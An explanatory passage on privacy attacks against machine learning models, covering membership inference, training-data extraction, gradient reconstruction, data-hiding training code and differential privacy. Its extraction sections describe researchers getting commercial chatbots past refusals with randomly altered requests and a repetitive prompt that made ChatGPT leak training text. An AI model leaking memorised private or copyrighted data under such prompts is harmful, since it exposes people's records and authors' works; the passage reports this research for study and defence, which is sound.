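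The researchers give two explanations for the attacks' weak results. First, developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text and usually go through it only about once, so a single document has little effect on the weights. Second, non-members, the documents left out of training, share much of their text with the training data. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also appeared in the training text, so the model had been trained on parts of them. When the researchers kept only non-members with little overlap, the best AUC for medical papers rose from 0.56 to 0.79. The GitHub result does not fit the second explanation neatly, because code had the highest overlap and was still the easiest to attack.

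When texts overlap, it is also unclear what counts as a member. Duan and colleagues changed a single random token in some training texts, and the attacks classified nearly all the altered texts as non-members. But someone worried that a model had trained on a leaked memo giving a product's launch date would be just as worried about a lightly edited copy.

### Successes that came from the calendar

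Other researchers had reported AUCs above 0.7 on large language models. They often did not know what was in the training data, so they treated documents from before a model's cutoff date as members and documents from after it as non-members. Duan and colleagues repeated their own Wikipedia test with non-members written at least three years after the members. The best AUC on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80 because the attack was partly detecting the age of the articles.

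Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that this problem was widespread. They built simple classifiers that used the documents but never queried a model, and these beat the best published attacks on all eight evaluation sets they examined, including the four below.

| Evaluation set | False positive rate | Members caught by the best published attack | Members caught without querying a model |
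|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events, before 2017 and after 2022 | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books from Project Gutenberg | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Scientific papers, all earlier ones and those of March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Scientific papers, February and March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

For Wikipedia, checking whether a text mentioned a date in 2023 or later beat the published attack. Even one month made a difference, since papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain terms such as "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March. An attack that does worse than a classifier with no access to the model provides no evidence that the model leaks anything, although the published attacks may still have found some trace of membership.

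### Stronger attacks on language models

The near-chance results could also have come from weak attacks, because Duan and colleagues trained no shadow models for any of the five they tried. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2 on web text and running LiRA with 128 shadow models per attack. They trained each model discussed below for one pass over its data, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

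| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA clearly did better than guessing, so pretraining does leave traces of individual documents. But in this experiment the AUC never reached 0.7 and did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Larger models also got more training text. When Hayes and colleagues gave models of all sizes the same 8.3 million documents, the larger ones leaked more. Repeated training on the same data also increased leakage. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

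In another test, 713 of the 1,000 documents with the highest LiRA scores were members. Half of all the candidates were members, so a random choice would have included about 500. If only 1% of the candidates had been members, the same strength of evidence would mean that about 2.4% of flagged documents were members. Many of the answers for individual documents also changed when the researchers retrained the target model with the documents in a different order. They could not practically recover the text of any of the 713 members from the model.

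Hayes and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what attacks that use less compute could achieve under the same conditions. The bound may not hold for commercial models, which are far larger and may see some documents many times. Nobody is likely to check this directly, because that would mean training dozens of copies of such a model. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) still described the size of the training data and the overlap between members and non-members as obstacles to detecting membership.

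### Fine-tuned models leak more

When a company fine-tunes a public language model on its own documents, it usually makes several passes over a small collection. This makes it easier for an attacker to test whether a document was in the training data, and the attacker can also compare the fine-tuned model with the public original. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) showed in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* that an attacker who makes this comparison does not need shadow models.

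Their attack looks only at positions where the adapted model's top guess for the next token is wrong. Suppose a letter says that a patient is allergic to penicillin, but the model's top guess is "aspirin". If the original model gave "penicillin" a probability of 0.02 and the adapted one gives it 0.06, the log-probability has risen by ln 3, or 1.10. The model is still wrong, but it may have moved towards the right word because it trained on this letter. The attacker adds up all such rises (P) and all the falls (N) and computes

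EZ = P/N

If the changes at four wrong guesses are +1.10, +0.40, −0.30 and −0.20, then P is 1.5, N is 0.5 and the score is 3. A high score suggests membership. The attacker needs log-probabilities from both models but runs each one only once per document.

On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the attack identified 66.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the figures were 14.0% and 1.8%. The fine-tuning method made an even larger difference. The table shows the share of members identified at a false positive rate of 1% for models fine-tuned on news articles, either by adjusting all the weights or by using LoRA. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

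| Model | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

If 1% of candidate records were in the training data, half of the records flagged for the fully fine-tuned Llama 2 were in its training data, compared with 15% for the LoRA version. A hospital that adapts a language model to patients' letters should therefore prefer LoRA if it performs well enough, though the Llama 2 result shows that a LoRA model still reveals some information about which records it was trained on.

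These attacks work better when the attacker can compare the fine-tuned model with the public model it was made from. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) tested an attack on fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in many missing words at once instead of writing from left to right. With the original model for comparison, the attack had average AUCs of 0.902 and 0.942 on two models. Without it, these fell to 0.609 and 0.638. Fine-tuning a secret base model instead of a public one therefore gives the owner some protection.

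### Why a low loss is weak evidence in court

Copyright holders would like to use membership inference as evidence that a developer trained on their work. An author could show that a model has a suspiciously low loss on her book. To convince a judge, she would also have to show that such a low loss would be unlikely if the developer had not used the book, which requires knowing the test's false positive rate.

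Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can establish the test's false positive rate for a commercial model. Measuring it directly would require training the model many times on everything except the record, and counting how often the test still gave a positive result. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and could not afford to repeat the training if they did.

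They also reject the usual substitutes. The author could compare her book with books published after the model's cutoff date, but the test might detect the difference in age rather than whether her book was in the training data. She could compare works from just before and just after the cutoff, but this helps only if her book came out in that short period. The developer may also have collected its books a year before the cutoff, or added later material without changing the official date.

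She could instead compare the published text with her unpublished drafts. But a finished text is usually more polished than a draft, and publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but none of the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because the web has many articles about him. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book, which some authors have cited in a lawsuit against OpenAI, does not show that the developer trained it on the book itself.

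Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often wrongly flag records that closely resemble ones in the training data. A developer could show the court these errors and argue that it had trained on a similar record instead of the one in dispute.

Testing many documents together strengthens the signal. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models when it combines evidence from many documents, even though it usually fails on single documents. This could help a publisher with thousands of articles. But combining documents also adds up any difference in date or style between the publisher's articles and the comparison set, so a small bias could look like very strong evidence that the articles were in the training data. The method therefore needs a comparison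 set that differs from the articles only in not having been used for training.

### Random canaries

A publisher can create such a comparison set before the developer collects its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing a random string, called a canary, from a long list and hiding it in a web page's code, where programs that copy web pages will pick it up but readers will not see it. Later, the publisher computes the suspect model's loss on every string in the list and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the developer did not train on the canary, the model contains no information about which string the publisher chose, and all of them were equally likely. The probability that the chosen string is among the k lowest by luck is therefore at most

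k/|X|

where |X| is the number of strings in the list. If the list has 10,000 strings and the canary ranks in the lowest 20, the false positive rate is at most 0.2%. The publisher does not have to retrain the model or know anything else about its training data.

This guarantee depends on the publisher choosing the string at random and being able to prove when it did so, as with a watermark key. The choice must also not affect what anyone else writes, so a meaningless string works better than a character's name.

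Canaries address the objection about false positives, but they cannot help an author whose book is already in circulation. A developer that strips hidden code from web pages would remove the canary and keep the article. To run the test, the publisher needs the model's losses, which many commercial services do not reveal. The formula limits only false accusations, so a canary that ranks in the middle of the list does not clear the developer. A model trained on a string once among trillions of tokens may retain no measurable trace of it. The publisher could strengthen the signal by putting the same canary on thousands of pages, but repetition would make it easier for the developer to find and delete.

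## Recovering training data from a model

An attacker must already have a patient's record to test whether the hospital trained on it. Other attacks can recover data the attacker has never seen. Model inversion uses a model's answers to infer a missing detail about a person, or to build a typical example of a category. Extraction recovers exact training examples from a finished model. Gradient reconstruction recovers records from the adjustments that organisations exchange when they train a model together.

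### Inferring a missing detail

In 2014, Fredrikson and co-authors studied a model that recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose depends partly on the patient's genes. An attacker who knew a patient's dose and some basic facts about them could run the model with each possible genetic variant and see which one best fitted the dose.

The same method works on the hospital's classifier. Suppose one of its twenty inputs records whether the patient smokes. An attacker knows a woman's other nineteen values, and also knows that she developed cancer. The classifier gives her a 30% risk of cancer if she smokes and 10% if she doesn't, and 20% of women like her smoke. The probability that she smokes is then

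(0.2 × 0.3)/(0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.43

The classifier raised the attacker's estimate from 20% to 43%. But the calculation would work equally well for a woman who had never visited the hospital, because it relies on a general link between smoking and cancer. Inversion reveals something about the training records only to the extent that it works better on them than on other records. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* notes that it tends to, because of overfitting. The hospital could measure this leak by trying the attack on its own patients and on similar outsiders, then comparing the success rates.

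In 2015, Fredrikson and co-authors also reconstructed faces by adjusting an image until a face recognition model identified it as a particular person with high confidence. The image was recognisable because each of the model's categories contained only one person, so a typical example of the category looked like that person. It was not a copy of any training photograph. The same attack on the hospital's "diabetes" category would produce twenty values typical of people with diabetes, which might match no actual patient.

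### How researchers measure memorisation

Memorisation means that a model retains specific training examples in a form that someone can recover. It is easy to confuse with general ability. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that outputs the right number may have memorised the text, or it may have learned to multiply.

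Random canaries avoid this problem because nobody can work out a random string. In *The Secret Sharer*, published in 2019, Carlini, Liu and co-authors converted a canary's rank by loss into a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank)

If the canary ranks 20th among 10,000 strings, its exposure is 13.3 − 4.3 = 9 bits. If it ranks first, its exposure is 13.3 bits, the maximum. Each extra bit halves the number of strings an attacker would have to try to find the right one. A developer can run this test before releasing a model, but it measures only the exposure of planted strings.

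For ordinary text, the usual test takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. This gives a yes or no answer for a single attempt. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, use a more informative version that computes the probability of the whole continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

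p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, the probability of it producing a whole 50-token passage is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Someone would need about 200 attempts on average to get the passage once. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorised if this probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A model rarely reaches that average on 50 tokens of unfamiliar prose.

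They checked this threshold on a novel published after the models' training ended. Apart from a copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage had a probability above one in 10¹⁵, far below the threshold of one in a thousand. The test therefore produces few false positives, but it misses passages that a different prompt might have recovered.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and co-authors published the first large extraction study of a language model in 2021. They generated 600,000 pieces of text with GPT-2, whose weights were public, and selected 1,800 that the model predicted suspiciously well, for example compared with a smaller model. Of these, 604 were copies of training text, and some contained people's names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses. This one-third rate does not apply to GPT-2's output as a whole, because the researchers had picked the passages most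 likely to be copies.

GPT-2 had no safeguards and continued whatever text it received. Chatbots receive further training to answer questions instead, and in 2023 Nasr and co-authors tested whether this also stopped them from revealing their training data. They gave ChatGPT a simple, repetitive instruction that eventually made it stop responding conversationally and produce unrelated text, some of which came from its training data. They collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages for about $200.

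OpenAI had not disclosed ChatGPT's training data, so researchers compared the model's output with a large collection of web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters. The matches showed that conversational training had changed how the model responded without removing what it had memorised. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this leakage as a weakness of earlier versions of ChatGPT.

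### Whole books in open models

Cooper and colleagues measured how much of each of 200 books they could extract from 14 open-weight language models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several of the developers had used for training. The researchers tested a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, or about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. The main result, which averages would have hidden, was that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3 but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

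The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of his work. It shows the share of each book that lies in passages the model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1% or at least 50%.

| Model | Harry Potter, at least 1% | Harry Potter, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
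| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

The researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to write out nearly all of the Harry Potter novel in order, starting from only the novel's first few words. They controlled the method for selecting each word of the output, which commercial services don't allow.

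Larger models generally memorise more, but the table shows that size is not the only factor. The two Llama models are nearly the same size, yet the newer one memorised far more of Harry Potter. At the 50% level, the small Pythia model even memorised slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 did.

Longer prompts also recover more text. Cooper and colleagues tried prompts of 25 to 800 tokens on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Each increase in length revealed more memorised passages, but the gains shrank, and some long sections never became extractable.

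Famous texts are probably so easy to extract because they are repeated in the training data. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on Coates's book, and the researchers could extract only four short parts of it. These included passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, both of which appear on many web pages. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and co-authors had already found that the share of text they could extract rose steadily with the logarithms of model size, prompt length and the number of copies in the training data. A bestseller that thousands of websites quote is therefore at more risk than an obscure novel, even if each appears only once in a collection of books.

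### How much a model can hold

Morris and colleagues estimated the total amount of information that a language model can memorise. They trained small models on random strings, where there are no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and the string 704. A model that has learned a string gives it a higher probability, and so allows a shorter code for it:

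bits memorised = 704 − (−log₂ p)

where p is the probability that the trained model gives to the whole string. If the string now needs a code of only 104 bits, the model has memorised 600 bits of it. The researchers added up these savings over the entire data set and repeated the experiment with more and more strings. The total rose until the model was full, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

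Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not hold memorised data. The estimate is a lower bound, since training may not find the best way to store the strings. It also depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to another family of small language models and got about 0.78 bits per parameter.

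At 3.6 bits each, the hospital's 243 weights could hold 875 bits. If a patient's record takes 140 bits (seven for each measurement), that is enough for about six of the 50,000 patients. An 8-billion-parameter language model could hold 28.8 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token, so the model could not memorise everything. But an 80,000-word novel takes only about 450,000 bits at one bit per character, roughly what a good language model needs for English, so the model would have room for 64,000 such novels if it stored nothing else. These figures are rough, because the random-string experiments used models of at most 20 million parameters and a different kind of network from the hospital's. Still, a low average is little evidence that a particular text is safe.

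Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text from which they had removed every duplicate. When there was enough text, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen, so every apparent extraction was the result of good prediction. The results for Harry Potter are consistent with this, because that novel is one of the most widely copied texts on the web.

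### Books from commercial chatbots

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until the model complied.

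Their main measure is the share of the book that the model reproduced in the right order, in nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Altered requests before success | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
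| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But Harry Potter was unusually easy to recover. Although the researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, most experiments on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none could continue even its opening.

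The percentages can't be used to rank the companies' safeguards, because the researchers used different settings for each model. GPT-4.1's score, for example, was low partly because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, by which point it had reproduced about 3,200 words. When the researchers restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text, so a refusal doesn't show that the model memorized nothing more.

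Ahmed and colleagues warned the four companies in September 2025. By the end of November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface. On 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems. All four companies have since released newer models, and these results do not show how much training data those models have memorised or how well they prevent its extraction.

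For an author in a copyright case, a long extract is much better evidence than a low loss. Thousands of matching words can't be a coincidence, so the text must have been in the training data in some form, though it may not have come from the author's own edition. Ahmed and colleagues report that, in the two American cases decided by then, the judges noted that the authors had not shown substantial extraction. In a case that the music rights organisation GEMA brought against OpenAI, a German court found that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. OpenAI has appealed. Cooper and colleagues point out that their results make class actions harder, because a model may have memorised one author's book and almost nothing of another's.

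### Questions and answers from later training

Developers often regard the data they use after the first stage of training as a competitive advantage. This data includes carefully chosen questions with example answers, and problems for reinforcement learning. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that a model can reproduce much of it. In this later training, special markers separate the user's messages from the model's. When the researchers gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it made up a user's question and answered it. Many of these questions closely resembled ones from its training.

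They tested models whose developers had published the later training data, mainly OLMo 2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero, so they could look up the closest real example for each output. Counting matching characters suggested that the models had memorised almost nothing. In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced a multiple-choice question with the same wording and correct answer but different wrong options. Character matching gave this a score of 0.70, below the usual cut-off of 0.9, while a comparison based on meaning gave 0.99. The researchers estimated that character matching missed at least nine out of ten memorised examples.

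A similarity score can't always distinguish a remembered question from a new one of the same type. This hardly matters to a competitor as long as the questions are useful. Barbero and colleagues collected about 930,000 examples from OLMo 2, cleaned them up with Google's Gemini 2.5, and used them in place of the original data to train a base model. The new model matched or beat the original on several tests, including school arithmetic (78% versus 74%). It did worse on harder mathematics (17% versus 21%) and on following precise instructions (50% versus 66%).

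Models also repeated problems used in their reinforcement learning, sometimes word for word. This surprised the researchers, because that training rewards good answers and does not directly teach a model to reproduce the questions. For some problems, the probability that the model would write the question rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

This method does not directly work on commercial chatbots, because the provider inserts the markers and customers cannot control them. But the finding also applies to distillation. If a teacher model's answers contain pieces of its training data, a student model trained on those answers is partly trained on that data too.

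### Why output filters miss near-copies

A provider can compare each answer with the training data and block any long run of matching words. Some providers already do something similar. In the book experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, but Ahmed and colleagues found settings that avoided this.

Even a perfect filter of this kind would catch only exact copies. Suppose a clinic's training data contains the sentence "Maria Lopez, aged 52, tested positive for HIV in March 2019." The model could reveal the same facts by writing "In March 2019, 52-year-old Maria Lopez had a positive HIV test." The two sentences share at most three words in a row, so a filter that looks for runs of ten would miss the second. In 2022, Ippolito and co-authors showed that simple changes of style are enough to get memorised text past such filters.

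Copyright raises the same difficulty. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, they recovered none of the book by their measure. But the model wrote a scene with the same characters and events in different words, and copyright can cover more than exact wording.

A filter that compares meanings would catch more near-copies, but it would also block legitimate summaries and quotations. It would have to search a huge collection of training text for every answer, and the provider would have to keep that collection, including any secrets in it, close to a public service. A filter that blocks only text from the training data can also leak information, because an attacker can ask the model to repeat a suspected sentence and learn from the refusal that the sentence was in the data. Filters are still useful against accidental copying by ordinary users, but they offer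 no protection once the weights are public, since anyone can then run the model without a filter.

### Reading a record from a gradient

Federated learning lets several organizations, such as hospitals, train one model without pooling their records. A central server sends the current weights to each hospital. Each hospital calculates how the weights should change to better fit its own records, and returns only those changes. The server combines the changes and repeats the process. The changes can reveal the records, even though the records never leave the hospitals.

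Take a model with two inputs and one output score:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Let e be the slope of the loss L with respect to z, usually called the error. Increasing w₁ by a small amount changes z by x₁ times that amount, while increasing b changes z by the same amount as b. The slopes (gradients) that the hospital sends back are therefore

∂L/∂w₁ = e × x₁

∂L/∂w₂ = e × x₂

∂L/∂b = e

The server can divide each of the two weight gradients by the gradient for b to get the patient's record. If the weight gradients are 0.6 and 1.5 and the gradient for b is 0.3, the record is (0.6/0.3, 1.5/0.3) = (2, 5). This fails only when the error is exactly zero, because the gradient for b is then zero.

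The error can also reveal the diagnosis. In logistic regression with the cross-entropy loss, e equals the predicted probability minus the actual outcome (1 or 0). An error of 0.3 means the model predicted a 30% risk and the patient stayed healthy. If the patient had developed the disease, the error would have been negative. This attack works even if the model has memorised nothing, because the hospital has just computed the gradient from the patient's record.

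Hospitals normally add up or average the gradients of many patients before sending them. Suppose a second patient has the record (4, 1) and an error of −0.2. The summed gradients are 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 for the weights, and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 for b. Dividing the weight gradients by the gradient for b now gives (−2, 13), which matches neither patient's record. The server has three numbers but six unknowns, namely two measurements and an error for each patient.

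Larger layers give the server more equations, because each neuron mixes the patients in different proportions. If only one patient in the batch activates a particular ReLU neuron, the others contribute nothing to its gradients, and the server can recover that patient's record exactly by division. A dishonest server can choose the weights it sends out to make this happen more often.

In deep networks, division recovers the input to a layer. For the first layer, that is the record itself, but for later layers it is a set of intermediate values. Networks for images often begin with a convolutional layer, which uses the same weights all over the image, so its gradients mix contributions from every position. In 2019, Zhu, Liu and Han proposed a more general method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. The attacker starts with a randomly generated record, computes its gradients, and adjusts the record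 until they match the ones the hospital sent. This works best for single records and small batches. With larger batches, the search becomes slow, and many sets of records can produce nearly the same gradients.

Federated learning alone therefore does not guarantee privacy. Hospitals can make reconstruction harder by using large batches and by taking several training steps before they report a change. They can also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the hospitals' contributions. This works like using one very large batch, but it gives little protection if only two or three hospitals take part, or if the server controls some of the participants. Adding random noise can also hide individual records, but it makes the model less accurate.

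### Training code that hides data in the weights

A model can leak far more of its training data if someone designs the training to make it leak. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* considers a client who runs a stranger's training program on a secure machine with no outside connection. The program can read the data but can't send it anywhere, so it hides the data in the model, where the stranger can recover it once the client publishes the weights or opens a query interface.

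The simplest place to hide data is in the last digits of each weight. If the model works just as well with a weight of 0.7312 as with 0.73124608, the program can change the weight to 0.73120067 to store a patient's age of 67. In the paper's experiments, each weight had 32 bits, and for most data sets the program could overwrite about 20 of them without reducing accuracy. A text classifier with 2.6 million weights held about 57 million bits of compressed text, or 70% of its training documents. At 20 bits per weight, the hospital's 243 weights could hold 34 patient records of 140 bits each, compared with about six by ordinary memorisation.

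A program can also store data in the model's weights during training. It can push each weight to be positive to encode a 1 and negative to encode a 0, or make the weights correlate with the pixel brightness of a training image. Both methods add a term to the loss that looks much like ordinary regularisation.

An attacker who can only query the finished model needs a different method. In one experiment, a classifier labelled photographs of faces as male or female, so each answer revealed a single bit. The malicious program added made-up images to the training data and chose their labels to encode real photographs. Each photograph had 2,500 pixels, stored at four bits per pixel, so encoding one took 10,000 made-up images. With 170,000 of them, the model memorised 17 faces, and its accuracy on real photographs fell by only half a percentage point. Anyone who knew how to generate the same images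 could send them to the model and rebuild the faces from its answers.

The client can destroy data hidden in the last digits of the weights by randomizing those digits or rounding the weights. This doesn't remove data stored in the weights' signs or in the labels of made-up images. Storing pixel values in the weights changes their overall distribution, but a client would notice only if they knew what distribution to expect for that model. The made-up images leave no visible trace in the weights. A query interface might reject them because they look nothing like real photographs, or limit queries to slow the attacker down.

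Encrypted memory and attestation do not help here, because they protect whatever program the client chose to run. Reading the program's code is better, but a reviewer could easily mistake the malicious parts for regularisation or data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered examples to the training data. For a classifier with 243 weights, the hospital can avoid the risk by writing its own training program, which takes only a few dozen lines.

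## Differential privacy and other protections for training data

Even if the training program is not malicious, the hospital's model can memorise patients' records. Deleting the patients' names before training protects them less than it seems to.

### Why removing names is not enough

In August 2016, Australia's health department published medical billing records from 1984 to 2014 for about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population. It had encrypted the ID numbers of patients and doctors and shifted every date by up to two weeks. In *Health Data in an Open World*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) describe how they identified patients without breaking the encryption of the patients' IDs, by looking for combinations of ordinary facts that fit only one person.

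Teague first looked for her own record. The data contained 17,310 women born in the same year as her. Only 59 of them had given birth in the same two years as she had, and 23 of those lived in her state. None of the 23 matched her children's exact birthdays, so she was not in the sample. If she had been, anyone who knew a few facts of the kind found on Wikipedia could have read 30 years of her medical bills.

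The team then searched for public figures, using news reports of births, injuries and operations. Seven of 43 searches found a unique match. A 10% sample should contain about four of 43 people, so some matches may be coincidences. Shifting the dates further helped little. With shifts of up to two weeks, more than 55,000 mothers had a unique combination of birth year and childbirth dates. With shifts of up to 90 days, more than 9,000 still did, and errors that large would spoil many studies of pregnancy.

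*Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) reports that Australia's privacy regulator responded by concluding that the patients were "not reasonably identifiable", and that the government tried unsuccessfully to make re-identification a crime.

The hospital's twenty measurements could identify a patient in the same way. Deleting names is still worthwhile, because a model can't output a name that wasn't in its training data. But an insurer that already has a patient's measurements can run a membership test without her name.

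### A limit on the influence of one record

Differential privacy leaves the records as they are and limits how much any one of them can affect the result. Let M be a training program that makes some random choices, and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ by one record. In the definition that Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, use, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set A of possible results,

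P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ

With a small ε, every result is almost equally likely whether or not the data includes a given patient. δ allows a small chance that this guarantee fails, and it has to be far below one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a program that published the full record of one patient picked at random from 50,000 could satisfy the definition with a δ of about 1/50,000.

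The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let A be the set of all models that would lead an attacker to say "member". The probability of getting such a model is the attack's true positive rate if the record was in the data, and its false positive rate if it was not. Therefore

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

This holds for LiRA and for attacks not yet invented, even if the attacker knows all the other records. The table leaves out δ and uses a false positive rate of 0.1%.

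| ε | e^ε | Most members an attack can catch | Highest share of correct flags if 1% of candidates are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 91% |

For ε = 8, the formula gives 298%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%. The 99.97% figure comes from applying the definition with D and D′ swapped, and is no more useful. At ε = 1, the insurer from the HIV clinic example would learn very little, since a flagged applicant's chance of being a patient rises from 1% to at most 2.7%.

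Nothing anyone does with the finished model weakens the guarantee, so the hospital could publish the weights. But each new use of the same records adds to the patients' total privacy loss. The simplest rule is to add the ε's, so ten models with ε = 1 each could bring the total to ε = 10.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

The standard training method with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each step, the program picks a random batch of records and computes a separate gradient for each one. It shortens ("clips") any gradient longer than a fixed length C, adds up the clipped gradients, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate. It then divides by the batch size B and adjusts the weights in the opposite direction:

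private gradient = (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / B

Suppose C and σ are both 1 and the batch contains two patients, with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first has length 5, so the program shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5 and is unchanged. Their sum is (0.9, 1.2). If the random noise is (−0.7, 0.5), the noisy sum is (0.2, 1.7), which the program divides by two to get (0.1, 0.85). Removing either patient would change the sum by at most 1, which is about the size of the noise. The result therefore gives little evidence of whether that patient was in the batch, and the division that recovered a patient's record from a raw gradient no longer works.

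Patients whose outcomes the model predicts poorly produce the largest gradients, so clipping affects them most. These patients are also the easiest to expose with LiRA. But clipping also means the model learns less from unusual cases, and its accuracy may fall most for small groups of patients.

The program must also track the total privacy loss over thousands of steps. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced the moments accountant, which gives a tighter upper bound on this loss. With σ = 4, 1% of the records in each batch and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives ε = 1.26 after 100 passes over the data, whereas the earlier method gives 9.34 for the same training. After 400 passes, the figures are 2.55 and 24.22.

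Newer methods aim for a better model at the same ε. DP-SGD draws fresh noise at every step, so errors accumulate in the weights. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) describes methods that subtract part of the earlier noise at later steps. For example, if the program adds 2 at one step and draws 1 at the next, it might add 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 at the second step, leaving a total error of 2 rather than 3. The draws have to be somewhat larger to keep the same guarantee, but the final weights can still be more accurate. These methods usually have to store old noise, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. *DP-λCGD* (2026) reports better results than DP-SGD with essentially the same memory use.

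### What counts as one record

Differential privacy protects whatever the program treats as one record. If a patient visited the hospital ten times and each visit has its own row, ε = 1 per row allows up to ε = 10 for the patient. The hospital could instead clip the combined gradient of all her rows. That would protect her whole history, but the program would learn less from patients with many visits.

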